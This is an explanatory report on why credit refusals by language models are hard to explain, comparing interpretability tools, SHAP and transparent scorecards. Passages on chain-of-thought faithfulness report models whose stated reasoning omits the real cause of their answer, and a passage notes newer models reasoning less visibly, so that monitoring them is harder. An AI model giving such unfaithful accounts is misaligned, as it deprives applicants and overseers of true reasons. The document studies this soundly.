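Unlike a scorecard, a language model has no line that takes points off for late payments. Its weights start out as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them using ordinary text. At each token, the program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the resulting penalty, called the loss, as

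L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th of N tokens. Suppose a training text contains the words "refused because of late payments", and the model gave "payments" a probability of 20% after "late". That token adds −ln 0.20, or about 1.61, to the sum. The program works out how a tiny change in each of the seven billion weights would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If "payments" now gets 25%, its penalty falls to 1.39. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

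The training formula does not reward the model for keeping "debt burden" in one place or for using it the way a credit officer would. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, a company building an alternative kind of language model, argue that ordinary training creates no readable interface tied to the prediction. People have to work out what the weights do by studying the finished model.

### Several meanings in the same numbers

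A model's hidden states are hard to interpret because each number in them usually plays a part in many meanings, and each meaning is spread over many numbers. The best-known explanation is superposition. When a model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers, it encodes each concept as a direction, which is a particular combination of the numbers, and the directions overlap. Researchers call these concepts features.

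A small example shows how three features can fit into two numbers:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | 1 | 0 |
| Late payments | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Gap in income | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three directions are 120 degrees apart when drawn as arrows on paper. An applicant whose only problem is high debt has the hidden state (1, 0). To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in that feature's row, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. High debt gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Late payments and the gap in income each give −0.5, which becomes zero. The layer thus recovers all three features correctly from two numbers. But a person who looks only at the first number learns little, because high debt raises it and the other two features lower it.

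The arrangement fails when features occur together. High debt and late payments add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the later layer reads each at half strength. The example applicant has all three problems, so the three arrows cancel to (0, 0), the same hidden state as an applicant with no problems. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely appear together. A real hidden state with 4,096 numbers has room for a great many directions that barely overlap, so the interference is much smaller. But anyone who wants to read the hidden state must first find those directions.

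Researchers disagree about how far superposition extends. Besides attention, each layer contains thousands of neurons, units that respond to some combination of the numbers in the hidden state and add something back to it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic took the usual view in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), that neurons typically do several unrelated jobs, partly because of superposition. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), estimating that in one open model roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive and one for negative activity. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% estimate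 depends on what counts as one job.

Other recent work supports part of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron that seemed to respond to both password cracking and the Gospels was adding the name "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) offers a possible reconciliation, arguing that the compression happens in the hidden states and not in the neurons.

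Cleaner neurons would help researchers more than lenders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any moment. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), reports that in the model Tigges and colleagues tested, keeping predictions nearly unchanged took the strongest 320 neurons in each layer for each token. The reply also compared 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if every neuron had an accurate label, a lender would have thousands of labels for one refusal and no obvious way to reduce them to four reasons.

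### Factors that change each other's effects

The calculations in a language model are non-linear, so the effect of one factor, such as two late payments, depends on the others. A scorecard, by contrast, deducts the same number of points for two late payments whatever else is on the form.

Take a simplified neuron that stays silent until its combined input passes 1:

output = max(0, d + n − 1)

Here d and n are the strengths of the signals from the applicant's debt ratio and from the note. If both are 0.6, the output is 0.2. Removing either signal reduces the output to zero, so each looks responsible for the whole effect, and their shares add up to 200%.

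The opposite can happen too. Suppose another part of the network outputs d + n, capped at 1, and both signals are at full strength. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so someone who tests the factors one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both would reduce the output to zero.

Neurons in many current models also multiply two sums together, which makes the effect of each factor depend more on the others. Attention adds another dependency, since the model calculates from the text how much each token draws on earlier ones. The wording of the note could therefore affect how much of the debt figure reaches the last token, where the model forms its answer. A model repeats these steps through dozens of layers.

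In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of transparent designs, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the opacity of ordinary networks to pathways that are all active and highly entangled. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used several pathways for almost every prompt they examined. When they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one pathway led from features for Jordan to "basketball", while another made the model more likely to name a sport because the question contained the word "sport". A loan application might similarly activate one pathway from the debt ratio and another that makes "refuse" more likely for any text that sounds like financial trouble. An explanation that cited only the debt ratio would then leave out part of the cause.

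### Answers that vary

In the first section's example, the model gives "refuse" a probability of 69% and "approve" 31%. If software draws the answer at random using these probabilities, two runs for the same applicant would give different answers about 43% of the time (2 × 0.69 × 0.31). If the draw produces "refuse", chance is part of the true explanation, but no lender would say so in a letter. A memo written after the answer hides the role of chance, because once the model has written "refuse", it is likely to continue with arguments for refusing.

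The lender can avoid this by always taking the most likely token, but the answer can still depend on how the note is worded. The logits, the scores from which the model calculates its probabilities, were 2.0 for "refuse" and 1.2 for "approve". If a small rephrasing of the note lowered the score for "refuse" to 1.1, its probability would fall to about 48% and the answer would change, even though the applicant's finances were the same. This also makes the refusal hard to investigate, because any edit that removes a fact also changes the wording, and either could have caused a different answer.

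When a lender uses a model over the internet, the provider may change the model, or the hidden instructions around it, without changing the product name. If the lender investigates in June why the model refused someone in March, it may be studying a different model without knowing it. The lender can prevent this with a contract that keeps the version fixed or by running a downloaded copy.

### Secrecy

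Many providers of leading models do not release the weights, and often withhold the training data too. A lender using such a model sends text and gets text back, sometimes with a few token probabilities, but cannot inspect the model's hidden states or neurons.

Secrecy and technical opacity need different remedies. A provider can end secrecy by publishing the weights or showing them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and a court or regulator may be able to compel it to do so. Disclosure would not make seven billion weights intelligible. Research or a different design might, but neither helps a lender whose supplier refuses access.

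A lender that switches to an open-weight model can run its own experiments on it, but still won't have the reasons for a credit refusal. Anthropic has complete access to its own models, so how much its researchers can work out about them is a fair measure of the technical problem, apart from any limits on access.

### What it takes to trace one answer

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for following a language model's calculation on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

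The researchers start by training a second network to imitate the neurons of the first. This imitation consists of features that are silent most of the time and often respond to a recognisable theme, such as Texas. Training penalises it for errors and also for using many features at once:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

Here y is the output of the model's own neurons in a layer, ŷ is the imitation's approximation of that output, and λ sets how much weight simplicity gets relative to accuracy. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers label features by looking at the texts that activate them.

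Ameisen and colleagues put such an imitation in place of the neurons of a small test model and ran it on prompts that excluded the easiest cases. Its most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add correction terms, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference, and they copy the original's attention patterns. The corrected version gives the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

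Next, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature affects each later one by multiplying its activity by the weight that connects them. A feature with activity 2 and a connecting weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. These contributions can be added together because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. The result is an "attribution graph", a map of the steps from prompt to answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers cut the number of features and other points on the map to about a tenth, which typically loses 20% of the behaviour explained, and tens of thousands of links may remain. They then group related features by hand.

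The map is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it on that model. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the map showed one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features inside Haiku and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that Haiku used the Texas step.

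The arithmetic example matters most for anyone who plans to ask a model for its reasons. Haiku correctly answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. The map showed two parallel pathways. One estimated the sum at around 92, the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two pathways.

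Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to add through adjustments that improved its answers, and it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. Nothing forced the explanation to match the method. In the same way, a refusal letter could cite the debt ratio when the note was the deciding factor. The arithmetic problem shows that a correct answer and a sensible explanation can come from different processes, though a single example does not show how often this happens.

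One of the medical examples is closer to a credit decision. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named, were active inside the model. The pregnancy contributed most to those features, followed by the blood pressure and then the other facts. Suppressing the features changed the suggestion to one that fits a different diagnosis. A lender would like this kind of ranking of the facts behind a refusal. But this was a textbook case, and in a less clear-cut example about chest pain, the researchers could not tell from the map whether the model was weighing the two likely diagnoses against each other.

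Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the map captured only a small fraction of what the model did. The method also shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it, which could be the main thing to explain if a refusal depended on the note. Anthropic has since published an extension to cover attention.

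Once the tools are in place, a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture for one prompt, and longer to confirm it. At that rate, 1,000 refusals would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, and most would yield no useful result if the success rate were similar. Gao and colleagues add that experiments on internal parts give very fine-grained findings, which are hard to combine into an overall account of what the model does.

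### What the 2026 results add

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, substantially reduced this labour by using a language model to group the features. On 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, it found the intermediate step, the state, in 97, and its groups were as easy to interpret as those people had made. But loan applications, unlike prompts about state capitals, have no known intermediate step to look for. Faster grouping also does not correct errors in the imitation network.

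Other methods translate hidden states into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in text and another to rebuild the hidden state from that description. They applied the method to models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions included traits that the model could infer from context, such as a user's gender or occupation. A fair-lending examiner would want to know about such inferences, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by sex. However, finding a trait in a hidden state does not prove that it affected the answer. The training also rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful ones.

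In July, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reported a way to read some of the concepts a model is using but has not written down. The underlying paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls this method the Jacobian lens. For every token in the vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later, on average across 1,000 varied texts. Applying the lens to a hidden state gives a ranked list of words. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list included "spider". When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

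These readable patterns hold only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model lost nearly all its ability to reason in several steps, but it could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and pull facts from passages about as well as before. A model might choose between "approve" and "refuse" by reasoning in several steps or by making a quick classification, much like judging sentiment. If it makes a quick classification, the reasons may never appear among the readable concepts.

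In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which excludes "debt-to-income ratio", and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but they present this result as preliminary.

These methods have been applied to recent commercial models. The Jacobian lens work used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Cammarata reports similar findings about neurons in models with trillions of weights. The methods provide partial readings rather than complete accounts of decisions, and newer models may be harder to follow through their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving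 problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to the same update, Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of these models fully but now concentrates on nearer-term safety problems, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata is more optimistic about complete understanding. But a lender should not plan on buying a full trace of each refusal soon, since two of the best-equipped teams no longer have full understanding as their main goal.

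### Did the debt ratio or the note drive the refusal?

Suppose the lender gave the example applicant's file to a language model, and the model answered "refuse". The lender now wants to know whether the cause was that debt payments take up 40% of the applicant's income or the note about the gap in income.

If the lender used an online service that returns only text, secrecy rules out any look inside. The lender can send the file again with changes, but random draws and unannounced updates may spoil the comparison. With a downloaded model, a fixed version and the most likely token, those obstacles disappear, and the lender can measure how far "refuse" leads "approve" in the logits. Hypothetical results might look like this:

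| | With the note | Without the note |
|---|---|---|
| Debt payments at 40% of income | "Refuse" leads by 0.8 | "Approve" leads by 0.2 |
| Debt payments at 30% of income | "Approve" leads by 0.3 | "Approve" leads by 0.4 |

Lowering the debt ratio alone shifts the result by 1.1 towards approval, and removing the note alone shifts it by 1.0. Making both changes shifts it by 1.2, not by the sum of 2.1. The refusal came mostly from the combination of the two factors. The lender can truthfully say that both mattered, and under Regulation B it would probably have to name both. It cannot say how much each contributed, because the factors interact non-linearly and there is no single correct way to divide the refusal between them.

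Superposition makes it harder to find out what in the note affected the model's output. Removing the note takes away the gap in income, the reason given for it and the applicant's writing style together. To separate them, the lender would have to find the right direction among thousands of overlapping ones, or rewrite the note many times and hope that each version changed only one thing. If the applicant had mentioned an illness and the model reacted to that, the lender would have relied on health data, which European law forbids in this assessment. None of the four results in the table would reveal this.

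## Explaining an opaque model after it has decided

The usual alternative to a glass box is to choose the model that predicts default best and then use a separate method to work out which factors led to each refusal. Most of the evidence for this approach comes from models that take a table of figures, such as income and late payments, and it applies only partly to a language model that reads an applicant's note.

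### The case for keeping the most accurate model

A lender that relies on a model that predicts badly will refuse people who would have repaid, and an accurate explanation of the refusal is little comfort to them. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared several models on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The test group included 5,095 borrowers who had repaid. Logistic regression, a simple formula that works much like a scorecard, wrongly flagged 570 of them as likely to default. A combination of five complex models wrongly flagged 40. It also missed fewer of the borrowers who did default (364, compared with 473 for logistic regression).

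FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that tests financial technology, has done the most to show how lenders can explain such models. Its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) came out of discussions with a group of banks convened by the OCC, though it does not necessarily represent the OCC's views. When FinRegLab announced the framework, it cited its earlier simulations, in which machine learning raised approval rates by as much as 4% at levels of risk that mainstream lenders would probably accept. It estimated that this would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages at 2023 volumes.

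The most complex model is not always worth using. Pratama and Tseng's combination caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. But a random forest is also too complex for anyone to see directly why it made a decision, so a lender that chose it would still need a way to explain its decisions.

Supporters of this approach can also point out that United States law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, not an account of the whole calculation. Lenders therefore need a tool that reliably picks out a few factors, and many now use SHAP.

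### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) dates from 2017 and uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint project fairly among its participants. In lending, the participants are the factors in the application, and the formula divides the predicted risk among them. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted the formula for refusals at the American bank Wells Fargo.

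Take a model with only two factors and these invented risks of default:

| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 5% | 10% |
| High debt | 10% | 35% |

The lender first picks a reference applicant, here an approved one with low debt and no late payments. The refused applicant has high debt and late payments, so the method has to divide the 30-percentage-point gap, from 5% to 35%, between those two factors.

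It starts from the reference and adds the refused applicant's problems one at a time. If high debt comes first, the risk rises from 5% to 10%, and late payments then raise it from 10% to 35%. In that order, debt accounts for 5 points and late payments for 25. If late payments come first, the figures swap. SHAP takes the average over all possible orders:

share of high debt = ½ × [(10 − 5) + (35 − 10)] = 15 points

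Late payments also get 15 points, and the two shares add up to the full gap of 30. Lenders usually do this calculation on a rescaled version of the probability called log-odds, which would also give the two factors equal shares here. With three factors, there are six orders and eight combinations to evaluate. With 20 factors, there are more than a million combinations, so the software samples them or uses shortcuts designed for particular kinds of model.

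Without the high debt, the refused applicant's risk would fall from 35% to 10%, a drop of 25 points rather than the 15 that SHAP attributes to the debt. Removing the late payments instead would have the same effect. Each problem alone adds 5 points, and having both adds another 20. SHAP splits those 20 points equally between the two problems, but removing either problem removes all 20.

Both figures are correct. The 15 is a share of the difference between two applicants, and the 25 is the effect of changing one fact. The discrepancy between them may not matter for an American notice, because the lender should list both debt and late payments and does not have to print any numbers.

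This matters a lot if somebody uses the shares to advise the applicant. Subtracting the debt's 15 points from the 35% risk suggests that paying off the debt would leave the risk at 20%, far above the 10% at which the lender in the first section breaks even. The true figure is 10%, so a lender that approves anyone up to its break-even point would approve the loan, while a more cautious lender with a 7% limit would still refuse. The applicant cannot work out from SHAP's shares whether the loan would be approved. To write a counterfactual explanation, the lender has to run the model again with the changed data.

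The notice also leaves out that the risk came mainly from the combination. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) criticises the equal split for hiding such interactions and proposes a different way of dividing them. The two methods ranked the factors identically in 87.7% of the cases compared, so for most applicants the choice of method would not change which reason comes first.

### The choice of reference applicant

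The lender's choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose the lender with the 10% limit compares the refused applicant with an approved applicant who has late payments but low debt. Both applicants have late payments, so late payments now get a share of zero, and debt gets all 25 percentage points of the gap between 10% and 35%. Late payments are no longer a reason for the refusal, although the applicant and the model are the same as before.

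In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found a similar reversal in a simulation based on credit bureau data. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit card limits. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the delinquency was the largest factor. When they used only those with a more similar history of delinquency, who were using 27% of their revolving credit on average, the applicant's use of revolving credit became the largest factor.

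Regulation B's commentary lets lenders compare a refused applicant either with applicants at or just above the passing score or with all applicants. According to FinRegLab, many lenders compare refused applicants with approved ones, some use everyone who applied, and others measure how far the applicant fell below the highest possible score. A lender should choose and record the reference group before it looks at individual cases. Otherwise an examiner cannot reproduce the reasons, and the lender could pick whichever comparison gives the least embarrassing reasons.

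To calculate the shares, the software also has to run the model on mixtures of two people's data, and some of these mixtures are impossible. The percentage of a credit card limit in use is the balance divided by the limit, so replacing only one of these three values creates a record that no applicant could have. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing all three together. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) lists among the common criticisms of SHAP that it is sensitive to unrealistic inputs and that someone could deliberately manipulate its results.

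SHAP also traces a prediction back only as far as the model's inputs. In Pratama and Tseng's combined model, a record of past default ranked 16th out of 17 inputs, but another input, the loan's internal grade, already reflected past defaults. A notice based on these figures would cite the grade but not the defaults behind it. Similarly, if a language model turned the example applicant's note into "income stability: low", SHAP could show that the rating counted against the applicant but not what in the note had caused it.

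### Tests on refused applicants

Blattner and Spiess (2023), working with FinRegLab, carried out the most thorough public test of these tools in lending, reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. They took 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools each had to identify four factors behind every refusal. Some used SHAP, and others used LIME, an older method that fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant.

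One test looked for other applicants with similar values on the four named factors. If those factors really drove the refusal, the model should refuse most of these lookalikes too. A different test improved the four factors as far as the data allowed and measured how many applicants the model would then approve. The averages for the complex models, which used hundreds of factors, were:

| How the four factors were chosen | Lookalikes the model would approve (lower is better) | Refused applicants approved after the change (higher is better) |
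|---|---|---|
| SHAP, factors that raised the risk most | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The best SHAP tools clearly identified factors that mattered to the model's predictions. The factors they named also did better than a set of closely correlated factors, which is a harder comparison than random ones. LIME was much less reliable on complex models, and changing the factors it named often raised the predicted risk.

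Even with the best tool, changing all four factors got only 15% of applicants approved. Blattner and Spiess suggest that in a model with hundreds of factors, four can rarely change the result much. The reasons given may therefore be true but account for only a small part of the refusal.

The tools also disagreed with one another. For the same applicant and the same complex model, two of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four factors. The average rose to about 2.3 when the researchers grouped similar factors. Much of the disagreement was between near-duplicates such as 30-day and 60-day delinquencies, but a notice could still vary with the lender's choice of software.

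The study had no record of the true reasons, so it shows which tools did better but not how often any of them was right. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some factors from the companies, so the study did not test the wording that applicants would receive.

FinRegLab's 2026 framework turns this research into a procedure. It rejects lenders' early shortcut of building a simple copy of the complex model and explaining the copy. It recommends that lenders consider grouping related factors before choosing the reasons. In its example, the four largest SHAP values all concern recent late payments on cards, so a notice listing the top four would repeat one reason four times. Adding them gives 0.7 for late payments and leaves room in the notice for high credit use (0.2), large unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1).

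The lender then tests each reason by replacing the relevant data with data from a randomly chosen good applicant and running the model again. The predicted risk should fall, and the reason should drop down the list. In the two-factor example, replacing the late payments would lower the risk from 35% to 10%, which supports giving them as a reason. The lender should also test factors lower on the list. If changing one of those has a bigger effect, the notice has probably left out a principal reason.

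FinRegLab acknowledges that this check does not establish the complete truth, because several related factors can carry the same information. It is still much better than asking whether the reasons sound sensible, and a lender can run it on thousands of past refusals.

### Looking for concepts inside a language model

These tests require a list of named factors that the lender can change separately, which a note doesn't have. The lender could treat each sentence as a factor and delete or blank them out one at a time, but Madsen and colleagues warn that a model may react to how strange the damaged text is rather than to the missing information. Other methods look for concepts in the model's hidden states.

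The simplest is a probe. Researchers collect, say, 1,000 notes that people have labelled "stable income" or "unstable income" and record the model's hidden state h for each one. They then fit a small formula that predicts the label:

p(unstable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The weights w and the constant b belong to the probe, and the language model does not change. If the formula predicts the labels of new notes well, the hidden states contain information about income stability.

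Finding information in a model's hidden state with a probe does not show that the model used it. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which probes picked up information that a model ignored, and others in which probes worked well even on randomised representations. A stronger test is to erase the information from the hidden state and see whether the answer changes from "refuse" to "approve". This removes some false findings, though Madsen and colleagues argue that it still does not fully establish that the model uses the information it contains.

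Probes are therefore more useful as a warning than as a source of reasons. If a probe can predict from the hidden states which applicants have been ill, the lender cannot assume that health played no part in the decisions. But a lender with only this evidence would be guessing if it gave illness as the reason for a refusal.

A probe can find only the concept that somebody decided to look for. Sparse autoencoders search without a list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts each hidden state into a much longer list of numbers called features, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list. Its training minimises

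loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and λ again sets how much weight simplicity gets. The networks in Anthropic's circuit tracing are close relatives, but they imitate the neurons' output. In both cases, researchers label each feature from the texts that activate it. In 2024, researchers using this method found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for emotional states and for behaviour relevant to safety.

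When a model refuses credit, the active features might include "gap in employment" and "apologetic tone". The features are trained to reconstruct the model's hidden state, not to explain its answer, so a lender cannot assume that they are the model's reasons.

A 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues casts further doubt on such lists. As Madsen and colleagues summarise it, sparse autoencoders that started from different random numbers produced different sets of features. Versions with random components also did as well as fully trained ones on standard tests of whether features match known concepts and whether editing them changes the model's behaviour. Two examiners could therefore get different lists for the same refusal by the same model, and the usual tests might not show which to trust.

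Madsen and colleagues are building a rival design, so they stand to benefit if these methods fail. The result also does not show that every feature is meaningless. If researchers suppress a feature and the model's answer changes as they predicted, they have direct evidence about that feature in that case. Without such an experiment, a list of labels is only a set of guesses about the cause.

### A language model's own account of its reasoning

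Asking the language model why it refused is much easier. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A chain of thought is better evidence than a justification written afterwards, because the model calculates its answer partly from that reasoning. If the chain of thought includes "debt payments take 40% of income, which is too high", those words can make the model more likely to refuse.

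But the note's wording remains in the text that the model processes, so it can affect the answer even if the reasoning never mentions it. Researchers had shown by 2023 that models could give plausible reasoning that left out what had changed their answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to questions for newer models trained to reason at length, and found that the models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its wrong account of how it had added two numbers after it had answered, but Chen and colleagues' result shows that writing the reasoning first does not solve the problem.

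A lender can run the same kind of test. It could add a detail to the note that should not matter, such as the applicant's hobby, and run the model with and without it. If the answer changes but the written reasoning still mentions only debt, the reasoning does not fully explain the decision. The lender could also delete a step from the reasoning, such as the sentence about debt, and let the model continue from there. If the model still refuses the application, that sentence was probably not necessary for the refusal.

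Such tests can expose a false explanation, but an explanation that passes a few of them may still be false, because nobody can test every irrelevant detail. A chain of thought can give an examiner a useful lead, but on its own it is weak support for a legal notice.

### Turning credit scores into sentences

Lenders can also leave the decision to an ordinary credit model and use a language model only to explain it. Geng, Liu and colleagues tested two versions of this idea in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026). They trained a logistic regression and a tree-based model on 39,239 past loans from the American lender LendingClub, each described by 24 factors. They then gave 500 test cases to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

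In the first experiment, the language models received the correct ranking of factors and had to reproduce it. Their only error in 3,000 answers was writing "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years". That error would matter in a refusal letter, but an automatic check against the list of factors would catch it.

In the second experiment, the language models received the applicant's data and the predicted risk, but not the ranking, and had to name the four most important factors. On average, between 6% and 23% of their choices matched the true top four. Random picks from the 24 factors would match about 17%, so some of the models did worse than chance. After two worked examples, the best result rose to 52% for the logistic regression but only 38% for the tree-based model.

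Stronger language models released since then might do better, but they would still have to guess from what usually matters in lending unless they could see the credit model or run tests on it. The applicant's data and a single risk figure are not enough to determine why the credit model produced that figure, because different credit models can give the same risk for different reasons.

Copying a list correctly is also easier than writing an accurate paragraph. The answers in Geng and colleagues' first experiment contained no sentences and did not have to state whether a factor had raised or lowered the risk. Pratama and Tseng examined what can go wrong when a model has to write that explanation. They combined SHAP and LIME scores, gave the top factors to Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model with 2.7 billion weights, and told it to describe in two or three sentences how those factors had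 changed the risk.

In one case examined in detail, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model put the risk of default at 94%. The size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but Phi-2's explanation omitted it. The explanation attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and venture, all of which had lowered it according to the scores, and to home ownership status, which had raised it.

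The paragraph reads well, and a busy loan officer could easily approve it. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model relied on common assumptions about credit, such as that business ventures are risky. The scores were also inconsistent. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors but ranked them quite differently, and across 100 applicants, income moved the risk in its more common direction only 53% of the time.

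This single case shows that good instructions and correct inputs don't guarantee a correct letter, but it used a small model far behind current ones and doesn't show how often such errors occur. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks: whether every factor in the letter was among those supplied, whether the direction of each is right, and whether the most important one is included. If a letter fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead. Since a template can already state four reasons in plain words, lenders should ask what the language model adds before they accept the extra risk.

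### When a tested tool is good enough

FinRegLab replies to critics of these methods that a lender only needs a tool to work for one purpose on one model, and can test whether it does. Some variation between tools is normal, and traditional credit models also give slightly different results depending on the data and settings.

This is a good answer for a model with a moderate number of named inputs. In the two-factor example, the notice gives debt and late payments as the reasons whether the disputed figure is 15 or 25 points. A lender that groups its factors sensibly, fixes its reference group and runs the replacement test on a large sample has good reason to believe its notices. People can still disagree about what counts as passing, because different criteria for a faithful explanation can conflict, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026)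 discusses in connection with adverse action notices.

For such a model, the approach can meet the requirement that reasons be specific if the inputs are specific and the lender does not group them into something as vague as "credit history". It can also be accurate enough if the lender tests it. Completeness is harder to achieve, because even in Pratama and Tseng's model with 17 inputs, the four largest factors accounted for an average of only 72% of the total attribution, and models with hundreds of inputs spread the influence more thinly. Applicants can understand a reason such as "too many recent late payments" and dispute it if it is wrong, but they cannot learn from the notice what change would be enough to alter the decision. An examiner can check the reasons by repeating the calculation if the lender has kept the model, the data and the reference group.

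The reply is much less convincing when a language model decides after reading the example applicant's note. The replacement test does not work cleanly on a note because any swap changes both the facts and the wording. Probes and sparse autoencoders can suggest what to investigate, and a chain of thought can supply specific, readable reasons, but none has yet been validated in lending to the extent that SHAP has for tabular models. A lender that relied on these methods for a notice would find it hard to show that the reasons were accurate or complete.

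## Letting a small transparent model decide and limiting the language model's part

A lender can avoid most of the difficulty of explaining a black box by having a scorecard or similar transparent model make the decision from a short list of named factors. The language model is limited to extracting facts from documents beforehand or wording the decision letter afterwards. The reasons for a refusal then come directly from the scorecard's calculation. However, the lender may predict defaults less accurately this way, and the language model can still influence the decision through the facts it extracts.

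### Scorecards and additive models

Take an invented scorecard with four factors and a passing score of 160:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Monthly income | under 2,000: 20; 2,000 to 3,499: 40; 3,500 to 4,999: 55; 5,000 or more: 70 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | under 15%: 80; 15 to 24%: 65; 25 to 34%: 50; 35 to 44%: 35; 45% or more: 10 |
| Late payments in the past year | none: 55; one: 40; two: 20; three or more: 0 |
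| Time in current job | under 1 year: 10; 1 year: 25; 2 to 4 years: 35; 5 years or more: 45 |

The example applicant gets 40 points for income, 35 for the debt ratio, 20 for late payments and 25 for time in the job. The total is 120, so the lender refuses the loan. Anyone with the table and the form can repeat the sum.

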